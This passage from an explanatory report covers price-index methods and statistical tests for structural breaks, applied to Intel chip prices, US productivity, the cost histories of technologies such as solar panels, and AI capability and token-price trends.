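| Best price per point | $3 | $2 | $2 |
| Change in matched-model index | | −33% | 0% |

In both versions of year 2, a buyer can pay a third less per unit of performance than the year before. If the maker cuts the price of A to keep it competitive, the index captures the gain through A's lower price. If A stays at $300, the index doesn't change. The same happens if the maker launches a still better chip C at $300 in year 3, so the index can stay flat for as long as the maker keeps releasing better chips without changing its prices.

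Intel introduced the i5-6400 chip at $182 in 2015 and its replacement, the i5-7400, at the same price in 2017 (Adams and Sawyer, 2024, *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*). The new chip ran at 3.0 gigahertz instead of 2.7 and had the same number of cores (the separate processors on a chip).

Byrne and colleagues replaced the matched-model method with a hedonic regression of the same form as Zhu's, which they ran on each pair of consecutive years. They measured a chip's quality by its score on a standard set of performance tests. At a given score, the list price fell by 64 per cent from 2010 to 2011 (a log change of −1.027) and by 22 per cent from 2012 to 2013 (a log change of −0.251).

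They used only the prices from each chip's first year on sale. Outsiders cannot tell why Intel's list prices stopped moving. Intel may have kept older chips expensive and sold few of them, or given large customers unlisted discounts. In either case, the list prices of older chips are a poor guide to what most buyers were paying. In the example, an index that weighted A and B equally in year 2 would fall by about 18 per cent instead of 33.

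| Average yearly change | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic index, performance score | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic index, technical features | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The performance-based index, which Byrne and colleagues preferred, shows no slowdown. Processing power that cost $100 in 2009 would have cost $78 in 2013 according to the official index and $11 according to theirs.

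Applying the matched-model method to Intel's desktop list prices gives falls of 50, 23 and 5 per cent a year, almost the same as the official figures. So the gap comes from the method, not from the official index covering more kinds of chip.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since changed its approach. By February 2018 it had a hedonic model for desktop microprocessors and planned to re-estimate it every quarter.

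### How much of the slowdown was real?

Few economists would now defend a matched-model index for products whose prices never change, but rejecting that index still leaves uncertain how fast prices fell. When Byrne and colleagues described the chips by technical features such as clock speed and number of cores, instead of by performance, they also found that the fall in prices had slowed markedly (last row of the table).

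They argued that the feature-based index was wrong. Clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip performs per second, stopped rising after 2004 because faster chips overheated, and Intel improved performance in other ways. The feature-based regression implied that chips did not improve between 2010 and 2013, although their test scores kept rising.

Flamm took the opposite view and concluded that prices most likely appeared to keep falling as fast as before because variables were missing from the regression. Even if a score measured performance perfectly, features that cost money to make would still affect the price. For example, three Intel chips have almost identical scores for running one task at a time, between 71 and 73, but they have two, four and eight cores and list prices of $117, $339 and $999. If Intel sells more chips with few cores, the average price at a given score falls, and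 a regression that omits the number of cores treats this as a price cut.

The choice of controls makes an enormous difference. For Intel's list prices from 2009 to 2013, a regression on the single-task score alone gives a fall of about 45 per cent a year. With a score for running many tasks at once, the fall is about 30 per cent. With both scores and seven technical features, it is about 9 per cent. (Byrne and colleagues had reported very similar results from the two scores in their own data.)

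Another of their arguments relies only on chips with published test scores, which weakens it. The average list price of these chips at launch fell by 11 per cent a year from 2000 to 2013 while the chips improved, so the price at constant quality apparently had to fall even faster. But the average launch price of chips without scores fell much more slowly, from $198 in 2000–04 to $170 in 2010–13, so part of the 11 per cent may reflect which chips had scores.

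A cruder comparison uses no regression. According to Adams and Sawyer, the average performance score of Intel chips priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. Since the price range stayed the same, the price per point fell by about 10 per cent a year. This comparison covers a longer period and uses a different test. It also includes older chips still on sale, so it probably understates the gain for someone buying the newest model. Even so, 10 per cent is much closer to the slower estimates than to 42 per cent.

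Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 and also found a slowdown. They averaged four performance measures for general-purpose processors. Their logarithmic rates convert to annual declines in the cost of computation of about 36 per cent from 2000 to 2005, 19 per cent from 2005 to 2015, and 3 per cent from 2015 to 2022. They chose the break years in advance, so the figures do not show exactly when progress slowed.

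The last figure depends heavily on the computer's task. On one of the four measures, the cost fell by 11 per cent a year after 2015, and on another it rose by 15 per cent a year. The figure also depends on the type of chip. For GPUs, the cost of computation fell by about 28 per cent a year before 2015 and 17 per cent a year afterwards. An index that combines both types of chip gives a fall of 4 to 17 per cent a year after 2015, depending on how quickly one assumes buyers switched to GPUs.

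So some of the slowdown was probably real, although the official index exaggerated it. Later manufacturing problems are consistent with this, but they cannot explain the near halt of 2009 to 2013, because Intel kept to its two-year cycle until 2014. Flamm notes that the gap between generations then grew to almost five years.

### Technology, margins or measurement

An apparent break in a price series can come from technology, margins or measurement, and the series alone cannot show which. Measurement is worth checking first, because a faulty index also spoils any division of the price into cost and margin. The simplest check is to apply a second method to the same prices, as Byrne and colleagues did. If the break disappears, the next step is to determine which method handles new products better, since the one that gives a smooth line is not necessarily right.

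Checking margins requires the seller's accounts or, better, its production costs. Annual accounts can mislead when they cover many products or when the comparison starts in an unusual year, such as 2001 for Intel. Evidence about technology should come from something other than prices. Analysts can use the width of the smallest feature for chips, and the number of tokens a given chip produces per second or per unit of electricity for language models.

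All three causes can also operate at once. Language models are especially prone to the measurement problem, because developers often launch a better model without changing the old one's price.

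## US labour productivity and tests for a break of unknown date

Nordhaus used statistical tests to date breaks, as did Aizcorbe and colleagues. Economists developed such tests largely for macroeconomic data, and researchers have since run them on token prices. A standard example is US labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Its growth slowed in the 1970s and picked up in the 1990s, and both times economists took years to agree that the trend had changed. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) used the productivity of American durable-goods manufacturers to show how to test for a break when its date is unknown.

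### One line or two

The straight line that a steady trend makes on a logarithmic scale has this equation:

y_t = a + bt + e_t

Here y_t is the log price in period t, a sets the level of the line, b is its slope and e_t is the error, the difference between the log price and the line. If the trend breaks after period T, separate lines, each with its own level and slope, describe the log prices up to T and after it.

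Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit is not evidence of a break by itself. The Chow test, which Gregory Chow published in 1960 and Nordhaus used, compares the improvement in fit with the scatter that remains:

F(T) = [(SSE₀ − SSE(T)) / k] ÷ [SSE(T) / (n − m)]

SSE₀ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and SSE(T) is the sum around the two lines. There are n observations, k parameters that may change at the break (here 2, the level and slope), and m parameters in total in the two-line model (here 4).

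The table shows an invented series of twelve quarterly log prices. Its last row gives the value of F for a break after the quarter in that column.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log price | 6.00 | 5.50 | 5.60 | 5.30 | 4.60 | 4.50 | 4.10 | 3.42 | 3.28 | 2.78 | 1.92 | 1.60 |
| F | – | – | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.67 | 4.83 | 4.67 | 4.04 | 4.01 | – | – | – |

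The best single line falls by 0.40 a quarter and has a sum of squared errors of 0.640. Separate lines for quarters 1 to 6 and 7 to 12 fall by 0.30 and 0.50 a quarter, and their squared errors sum to 0.290. So F(6) = (0.350 / 2) ÷ (0.290 / 8) = 4.83.

If the trend were steady and the errors were independent and normally distributed, F would exceed 4.46 only 5 per cent of the time. An analyst who had chosen quarter 6 before seeing the prices, perhaps because a new supplier entered the market then, could therefore reject a steady trend at the 5 per cent level.

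The calculation is invalid if the analyst chose quarter 6 because the chart seemed to bend there. Choosing by eye amounts to trying every date and reporting the one with the largest F. Even in pure noise, some date will have the largest F, and that value tends to be well above the F at a date chosen in advance.

### The price of searching

Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 that analysts search for the break openly, by computing F at every possible date and using the largest value. That requires a higher threshold, which Donald Andrews worked out in 1993. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, recomputed the thresholds with ten times as many simulations. The correction mattered most for tests of eight parameters, where the old 5 per cent threshold had produced false breaks 8.4 per cent of the time.

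The thresholds apply to k × F. These are the 5 per cent values:

| Dates searched | One parameter may change | Two parameters may change |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 50% of the sample | 7.87 | 10.78 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

In the invented series, the largest value of k × F is 2 × 4.83, or about 9.7. The search left at least three of the twelve quarters on each side of the candidate break, so it covered the middle half of the sample and the threshold is 10.78. Because 9.7 is below that threshold, the break is not significant after a search, although it was significant when tested at a pre-chosen date.

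Even a critical value of 10.78 is too low for this series. Andrews's values hold for long samples, and Hansen (2012) warns in *Structural Breaks* that the search finds far too many breaks in short ones. The values also apply only when the explanatory variables have stable averages, but a time trend rises with every observation.

### Testing for a jump or for a new slope

A test that lets both level and slope change cannot show which of them did. To separate them, an analyst can write the two lines as one equation:

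y_t = a + bt + cD_t + dD_t(t − s) + e_t

D_t is 0 before the break and 1 after it, and s is the moment of the break. The jump, c, is the vertical gap between the two lines at s, and d is the change in slope. Testing c alone checks for a jump, and testing d alone checks for a trend break. In the invented series, the lines meet halfway between quarters 6 and 7, so c is 0 and d is −0.20, which means the series has a trend break but no jump.

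Economists often test growth rates, which are the changes in the log from one period to the next, to avoid modelling a time trend. In growth rates, a trend break appears as a lasting change in the average, which is easy to test for, while a jump appears as a single extreme value. A test for a change in average growth can easily miss a jump, and a researcher might even delete it as an outlier. Hansen tested productivity growth in this way, so the results concern trend breaks. Testing whether a price war caused a one-off drop in prices would require a different method.

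### How precisely a test can date a break

The usual estimate of a break's date is the date T with the smallest SSE(T), but this estimate can be very imprecise. In the invented series, F is 4.83 at its peak and only slightly lower, at 4.67, one quarter before or after.

Jushan Bai derived a confidence interval for the date in 1997. In the simplest case, where only average growth changes and the errors are independent, the 90 per cent interval is

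T̂ ± 7.7 × σ²/δ²

where T̂ is the estimated date, σ is the standard deviation of growth around its average, and δ is the change in the average. The result is in periods. Doubling the noise makes the interval four times as wide, and so does halving the size of the break.

Breaks in US productivity growth are hard to date precisely because growth varies so much from quarter to quarter. Kahn and Rich (2003) report in *Tracking the New Economy* that annualised quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points after the Second World War. Growth was about 1.3 points faster after 1995 than between 1973 and 1995. With these figures, the confidence interval for the break date extends 7.7 × (3.9/1.3)² = 69 quarters, or about 17 years, on either side of the estimated date.

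Bai's interval may still be too narrow. It tends to miss the true date too often when the break is small or moderate, a weakness that Eo and Morley (2015) trace through several earlier studies. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller proposed an alternative that avoids this, at the cost of much wider ranges. Hansen applied both methods to US economic growth from 1960 to 2011:

| | Estimated date | Bai, 90% | Elliott and Müller, 90% |
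|---|---|---|---|
| Break in the growth equation | 1980 Q4 | 1979 Q2 to 1982 Q2 | 1981 Q2 to 2011 Q2 |
| Break in the size of fluctuations | 1983 Q3 | 1983 Q2 to 1983 Q4 | 1980 Q4 to 1993 Q4 |

For the growth equation, the Elliott and Müller range covers thirty years and excludes the estimated break date. The sum of squared errors had no clear minimum, as one would expect if the break were weak or absent. For the size of fluctuations, the minimum was sharp, and the variance fell from 14.8 to 4.9. A break in variance does not necessarily change the central forecast, but it changes how far a new observation must be from that forecast to count as a surprise.

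### Several breaks, and what Hansen found

A long series may break more than once. Bai and Pierre Perron developed a procedure that finds the dates that together minimise the squared errors for any given number of breaks. Trying every combination would be slow, since there are about 46 million ways to place three breaks in 650 monthly observations. Their algorithm avoids most of this work by calculating the fit of each possible segment once and reusing the result. Researchers can also find one break, split the series there, and test each part for another.

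Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, reports that Hansen, using data up to April 2001, found a significant shift in productivity growth in the mid-1990s. The estimated date was around 1994 for some series and 1997 for others. Hansen found no evidence of a break in the early 1970s, although economists usually date the great productivity slowdown to about 1973.

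*US Labor Productivity*, part of the documentation for strucchange, a software package for such tests, repeats the exercise on the durable-goods series, which starts in March 1947. The model predicts each month's productivity growth from a constant and the previous month's growth. With one break, the best date is December 1981. With two, the dates are July 1965 and April 1991, and with three they are August 1956, November 1965 and April 1991.

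None of these dates could have been in the mid-1990s, because the package by default requires each segment to contain at least 15 per cent of the observations, which here rules out any break after March 1993. Hansen recommends the same rule in the lecture because estimates from very short segments are unreliable. Van Norden criticises the 2001 article for using methods known to be unreliable in the excluded part of the sample, where a break in 1994 or 1997 would fall.

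Even the number of breaks is uncertain. Calculated from the squared errors that strucchange reports, k × F for December 1981 is about 18, well above the searched threshold of 11.72. But the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, is −4,221 with no break and −4,220 with one. The lower score is better, so by this criterion the series has no break, though only narrowly. The F statistic also assumes constant noise variance, which may not hold over half a century.

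Other researchers have dated the shift in the 1990s differently. Van Norden cites one study that found a break in the third quarter of 1995 using output per hour, but not using output per person. Another study he cites found two breaks, in 1994 and 1998. Luca Benati found surprisingly little evidence of any break with the Bai–Perron tests and suggested that the trend changes gradually, in which case there would be no break date to find.

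### What can go wrong

The most obvious requirement is enough observations on each side of the break. Even with about two hundred quarters of data, the standard thresholds were misleading for Hansen's growth equation because it had seven parameters. The largest test statistic was 27, above the threshold of 26.72 for significance at the 1 per cent level. Hansen then checked the result with a bootstrap, which creates at least a thousand artificial series with no break and noise like that in the real data, and runs the full search on each. More than 10 per cent of these series produced a statistic as large as the real one, so the result was not significant even at the 10 per cent level.

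Strongly correlated errors also create false breaks. If a shock takes several years to fade, the observations that follow all lie on the same side of the trend line and look like a new trend. In a random walk, where shocks never fade, lines fitted to pure noise can appear to break repeatedly. Analysts can adjust the test for moderate correlation, but Hansen's bootstrap works only when the errors are uncorrelated.

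The business cycle causes a related difficulty. The economist Ray Fair argued that late 1995 was a low point in the productivity cycle, and that growth from 1995 to 1999 hardly improved after adjusting for this. The comparison of Intel's margins before and after 2001 also did not account for the business cycle.

Finally, test results can change because statistical agencies revise their figures for years. Van Norden collected the versions of Canadian output and employment data published each quarter from 1976 to 2009 and tested what a researcher would have concluded at the time. The evidence for a slowdown since 1990 varied considerably from year to year, partly because of revisions and partly because each new year of data changed how earlier years looked.

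### How soon a break becomes visible

The latest break matters most to forecasters, but the standard tests are weakest at detecting it. A rough calculation shows how long detection may take. Suppose the old average growth rate is known exactly and growth has a standard deviation of σ per period. The average over h new periods then has a standard error of σ/√h, so a change of δ exceeds two standard errors only when h is greater than 4σ²/δ². With the productivity figures above, this takes 36 quarters, or nine years. For a price whose quarterly log changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, a change of 0.2 in their average would show in about four quarters.

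Economists recognised the 1990s change after about five years, helped by data revisions in 1998 and 1999. Kevin Stiroh looked at figures up to the third quarter of 1998 and judged that it was still too early to tell. Most forecasters' estimates of long-run growth barely moved until 1999, then rose sharply in 2000. The 1970s slowdown took longer to recognise. Kahn and Rich recount the common view that policymakers missed it and kept interest rates too low, and that double-digit inflation followed.

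*Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) proved that rerunning the test whenever new data arrive is certain to produce a false alarm eventually, since each new test is another chance for one. It gave procedures that keep the total risk of a false alarm at a chosen level however long the monitoring continues. The analyst estimates a relationship over a period known to be stable and then checks whether new data still fit it. *Monitoring Structural Change in Dynamic Econometric Models* (Hornik, Kleiber and colleagues, 2002) extended this approach.

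Guarding against false alarms slows detection. The strucchange example with Hansen's productivity data uses 1964 to 1979 as the stable period and starts monitoring in January 1980. The alarm comes in August 1998 or May 2000, depending on how the permitted error grows over time. If productivity growth changed in 1994 or 1995, the delay was roughly three to six years.

Other data can help detect a change in productivity's long-run trend. Kahn and Rich added consumption and wages, which should share that trend, and calculated that their method would have detected the 1990s change within one quarter. A later version needed about six quarters, and its estimates were unstable. In September 2006, the model estimated the chance that the economy had been in a low-growth state early that year at well under 10 per cent. By December 2008 the estimate for the same quarter was over 95 per cent, and 15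 months later it was below 60 per cent.

### Accelerations in AI progress

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to detect breaks in AI models' capabilities much more quickly. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using the method behind Epoch AI's capability index. They then searched for the date at which the best models' trend changed slope, and counted an acceleration as detected if the new slope exceeded the old one by a set ratio.

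They tested this on simulated data with a known acceleration. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 per cent faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a doubling, which is surprising because larger breaks show up much sooner in the rough calculation above. Perhaps the best models appear too rarely for any change to register within a few weeks.

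The method was fast but often gave false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it found one 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and length of the data. One likely reason is that it searches for the best date but then applies a fixed ratio, without the higher threshold that Andrews showed a search requires. Ho and colleagues call the detection method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations for closer study.

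With a false alarm rate of 38 per cent, an alarm is weak evidence of an acceleration. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance from 20 per cent to about 40 per cent.

On real data the method placed a break in April 2024, when progress went from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the twofold threshold. Other researchers found a similar change in the length of tasks AI models can complete, which went from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. The two findings support each other less than they seem to, because they cover many of the same models. The most obvious explanation for a speed-up is the arrival of reasoning models. The first of these came several months after the estimated break, but such dates are too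 imprecise for the gap to rule out that explanation.

The detection delay matters because AI companies have begun to set safety thresholds in terms of acceleration. Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common threshold for models that make AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months, measured mainly with Epoch AI's index. In the simulations, the method also took about three months to detect an acceleration under moderate noise. With noisier data, a company could pass the threshold well before the index showed it.

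## Cost histories of some fifty technologies and the size of ordinary noise

Tests for a break in trend at a particular date work badly on short series, and many technologies have only 15 or 20 yearly cost figures. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) pooled many short records to measure how far costs usually end up from a forecast that extends the past trend. A suspected jump needs to be compared with this usual forecast error.

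### Sixty-six records, fifty-three of them falling

Most of the figures come from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute. The database covers transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and it includes each technology mainly because somebody had published data on it. The chemical series all stop around the same time because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Some figures are prices and others are costs. Few allow for changes in quality, even for products such as television sets that improved enormously.

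Of 66 technologies, Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They dropped crude oil and American corn, which showed no clear trend, and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They made this choice using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had, so their tests probably make the method look slightly better than it is. The 53 are also unusual. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of the vast majority of technologies stay roughly constant after inflation.

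### Shocks that never fade

Farmer and Lafond assumed that every cost follows the same kind of process, a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in y_t, which is negative when the cost falls. The shock, n_t, is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, the technology's volatility.

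If a shortage pushes a cost 10 per cent above a fixed trend line, the forecaster expects the cost to return to the line. In a random walk, the 10 per cent increase stays, and the cost goes on falling at the old rate from the higher level. Every year of a random walk therefore brings a small permanent jump, and the analyst has to judge whether any jump is too large to be ordinary noise.

A record with m yearly changes gives these estimates:

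μ̂ = (y_last − y_first) / m

K̂² = Σ(yearly change − μ̂)² / (m − 1)

The estimated drift depends only on the first and last figures, so one odd starting year can distort it.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond add τ times the estimated drift to the latest log cost. The expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from not knowing the true drift. An error in the drift repeats every year, so its contribution to the squared forecast error grows as τ², but a longer record reduces it. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. The table gives the typical errors the formula predicts for a technology with a volatility of 0.15, about that of solar panels. An error of 2 means the cost turns out to be twice or half the forecast.

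| Years ahead | Typical error, 5 yearly changes | Typical error, 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 2.34 |

To pool errors across technologies, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by its technology's estimated volatility. Uncertainty in that estimate raises the expected squared error, in these units, by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. The factor is 2 for five changes and 1.07 for 33.

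### How well the predicted errors held up

They then put themselves in the position of past forecasters. At each possible date, they estimated the drift and volatility from the preceding six years of data, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

The errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it allows. The likely reason is that shocks in neighbouring years resemble each other, so they cancel out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's shock carry over part of the previous one:

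n_t = v_t + θv_{t−1}

The v's are independent, and θ sets how much of each one carries over. At long horizons, this carryover multiplies the expected squared error by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63. With that value, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon, and the errors had the predicted bell-like distribution.

This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose 0.63 to match the errors. The average θ they measured in the individual series was only about 0.25, and with that value the model failed the test on the distribution of errors. The gap may exist only because short series give poor estimates of θ. But occasional changes in drift would also make forecast errors larger than expected, and a high θ could be compensating for the model's omission of those changes. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience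 curves predict technological progress?*, had the same problem with 51 of these technologies. Their best-fitting value changed with the length of the record and the forecast horizon, which they took as a sign that the model was not quite right. They used an average of 0.19.

Varying the length of the record gives better evidence that trends are fairly stable. If drifts changed often, old data would mislead forecasters, and shorter records would give smaller errors. Farmer and Lafond found that errors shrank as they lengthened the record from 4 to 16 yearly changes, by about as much as a constant drift implies. Their data contain some clear trend breaks, but these were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. However, the comparison could include only technologies with long records, and a constant drift cannot describe cases like the cost of computing across the 1940s.

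### What the model said about solar panels

In 2013 dollars, the price of solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 ($256 at the time) to 82 cents in 2013, a factor of more than 2,000. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. Extending the drift to 2030 gives a price of about 15 cents. With θ at 0.63, the 95 per cent range runs from roughly 2 cents to $1.13, and the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 is about 5 per cent.

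Such wide ranges can still be more useful than narrow ones. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall from 2010 to 2020, all from the large models that inform climate policy. The projections averaged 2.6 per cent a year and none reached 6 per cent, but costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year. They also tested a later version of the random-walk method on past data for solar power, wind power and batteries, and most of the costs that followed fell inside its 95 per cent ranges. The method did worse on electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, because their cost record is short and volatile.

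### The same fall in three technologies

A fall of 40 per cent in one year is a log change of −0.51. Subtracting the drift and dividing by the volatility shows how surprising that fall is. The table gives the results for DRAM (the main working memory in computers), solar panels and geothermal electricity, using estimates from Lafond and colleagues.

| | DRAM | Solar panels | Geothermal electricity |
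|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | −0.446 | −0.121 | −0.049 |
| Volatility | 0.383 | 0.153 | 0.022 |
| Fall in an average year | 36% | 11% | 5% |
| Distance of a 40% fall from the average, in standard deviations | 0.2 | 2.5 | 21 |
| Years ahead of trend after a 40% fall | 0.1 | 3.2 | 9.4 |
| Fall exceeded about one year in 44 | 70% | 35% | 9% |

The price of DRAM should fall by at least 40 per cent in more than four years out of ten. For solar panels, a fall that large should happen about once in 185 years. For geothermal electricity, it would mean that something the model does not describe had happened, such as a new technology or a mistake in the data.

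AI Impacts' measure ranks the three in the same order, but it would not count even the geothermal fall as a discontinuity, because 9.4 years is below the ten-year threshold. The two measures differ because counting years ahead of trend does not account for volatility. A fall ten years ahead of trend is 10|μ|/K standard deviations, which is 22 for geothermal electricity but less than 3 for primary aluminium, whose price falls slowly and fluctuates a lot.

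Probabilities far from the average are somewhat suspect because they depend on shocks following a normal distribution, and extreme shocks may be more common than that distribution implies. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of this in the forecast errors as a whole, but the errors at horizons of one and two years were somewhat larger than predicted. Extreme shocks would produce that pattern, though chance could also explain it.

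A suspected jump can also be hard to detect because it inflates the estimated volatility. Suppose a technology has ten yearly changes in log cost with a true volatility of 0.1, and one year includes an extra fall of 0.5. That extra fall is five standard deviations by the true volatility. If the analyst includes that year in the estimate, the volatility rises to about 0.19 and the same fall appears to be only 2.4 standard deviations. It is safer to estimate the volatility from earlier years.

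Technologies that improve faster also tend to have higher volatility. Across the 53, Farmer and Lafond found that K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ|, and a curve fitted nearly as well. A tenfold fall in cost per year is a log rate of 2.30, far above that of the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, which had a rate of 0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. Extrapolating to 2.30 gives a volatility of about 1.8 with the linear fit and 0.9 with the curved one. Even at 0.9, a technology that gets ten times cheaper in a typical year would get between 4 and 25 times cheaper in two years out of three. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that very fast trends should also be very uneven.

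### Runs of shocks that look like new trends

The average of five independent yearly shocks has a standard deviation of K/√5, or 0.07 for solar panels. Even if the trend never changed, prices would fall by more than 17 per cent a year in about one five-year stretch in six, and by less than 5 per cent a year in another one in six. Shocks that carry over from year to year widen this range. With θ at 0.63, the two figures become 19 and 3 per cent.

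Solar costs fell by 15 per cent a year in the 2010s, which over ten years leaves a cost at 20 per cent of its starting level. A drift of −0.10 would leave it at 37 per cent, so the cost ended up lower than the trend implied by a factor of 1.9. That is slightly more than the typical ten-year error of 1.72 in the earlier table, and slightly less than the error of about 2.1 with correlated shocks. The comparison is rough, because the 15 per cent refers to whole installations and the volatility to panels alone. Something may well have changed in the solar industry, but a decade of much faster decline is not enough to establish it from the costs alone.

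A break in a trend can also be mistaken for a random walk. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that if a series fluctuates around a fixed trend line that breaks once, the standard tests cannot reject a random walk, however long the record, because the single lasting change looks like evidence that all shocks last. Perron reexamined 14 long American economic series to which economists had applied such tests. After allowing for a one-time drop in level at the crash of 1929, he could reject the random walk for 11 of them. He could also reject it for a separate series of postwar output after allowing for a change in slope at the oil shock of 1973.

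Perron had treated those dates as known in advance, and Zivot and Andrews objected to this in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*. The dispute matters because a search can find false breaks in a random walk. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold proved in *Spurious Break* (1995) that these tend to lie near the middle of the series. A year later they showed in *Spurious number of breaks* that the Bayesian information criterion also finds too many breaks in a random walk.

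It is usually impossible to tell from 15 or 20 observations which description is right. Farmer and Lafond did not rely on formal tests to choose between them. They preferred the random walk because it forecast better on average, especially over short horizons. An analyst with a short price series can at least check whether a supposed break still appears under both assumptions.

### Breaks in time and breaks against production

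So far the trend has run against the calendar. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed that costs follow cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. In logarithms, Wright's law is

y = y₀ + ωx

where x is the log of cumulative production and ω is a negative number. Each doubling of production then cuts the cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2^ω. Lafond and colleagues estimated ω at −0.38 for solar panels, which is a fall of 23 per cent per doubling.

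Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared how well Wright's law, steady exponential decline and several other formulas forecast the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law was the most accurate, but steady decline was nearly as good. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

The two laws perform alike because production usually also grows exponentially. If the log of cumulative production rises by r a year, Wright's law implies a steady drift of μ = ωr. For solar panels r was 0.318, and −0.38 × 0.318 gives −0.121, the same drift as in the price record. Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with both laws written as yearly changes and again found that Wright's performed only slightly better, even though they gave it the true figures for future production.

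The laws' predictions diverge when the growth rate of production changes. In this invented example, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 per cent. Production doubles every year at first and quadruples every year from year 3.

| Year | Cumulative production | Cost | Fall since last year | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | $80 | 20% | 20% |
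| 2 | 4 | $64 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 16 | $41 | 36% | 20% |
| 4 | 64 | $26 | 36% | 20% |
| 5 | 256 | $17 | 36% | 20% |

The cost has a clear trend break after year 2 when plotted against time, but follows one straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales. If production had quadrupled only in year 3 and then gone back to doubling, the chart against time would have shown a small jump instead of a trend break. A burst of production causes a break or a jump only if it is large compared with all earlier production, so such bursts are most likely in young industries.

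Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of uneven production to tell which law was right. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) examines such cases from American factories in the Second World War. INET Oxford, a research institute, explains in a summary of the paper that the effects of experience and time could be separated because military orders depended little on cost and output soared and then fell. The paper attributes the fall in wartime costs roughly equally to experience and time.

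If the same split held for solar panels, doubling the growth rate of cumulative production would speed up the yearly fall from 11 per cent to about 17, instead of the 21 that Wright's law predicts. The chart against production would then also show a break, but in the opposite direction, because each doubling would take less time and bring a smaller fall. Changes in equipment size can also bend that chart. For power plants, *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation* warns that a simple experience curve may underestimate the fall in costs while plants are getting bigger and overestimate it as they approach their maximum size.

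A straight line against production also doesn't prove that production drove the cost down. Cheaper products sell more, so a price cut made for some other reason can raise production and bring later points back towards the line. To rule this out, an analyst needs to know whether cost or production changed first, or needs a case like the wartime one, in which demand rose for reasons unrelated to price.

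## The cheapest model at a fixed test score, 2021 to 2025

Language models have an even shorter price history than most of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied. It starts in November 2021, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public at $60 per million tokens. Most cost curves drawn from the price lists since then track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed test score.

An early estimate came from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), by an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It tracked the price of the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $60 to 6 cents in three years, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83 per cent, the price fell 62-fold in the 20 months after GPT-4 appeared, or about twelvefold a year. A straight line falling tenfold a year fitted both curves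 fairly well on a logarithmic chart, so there was no obvious break.
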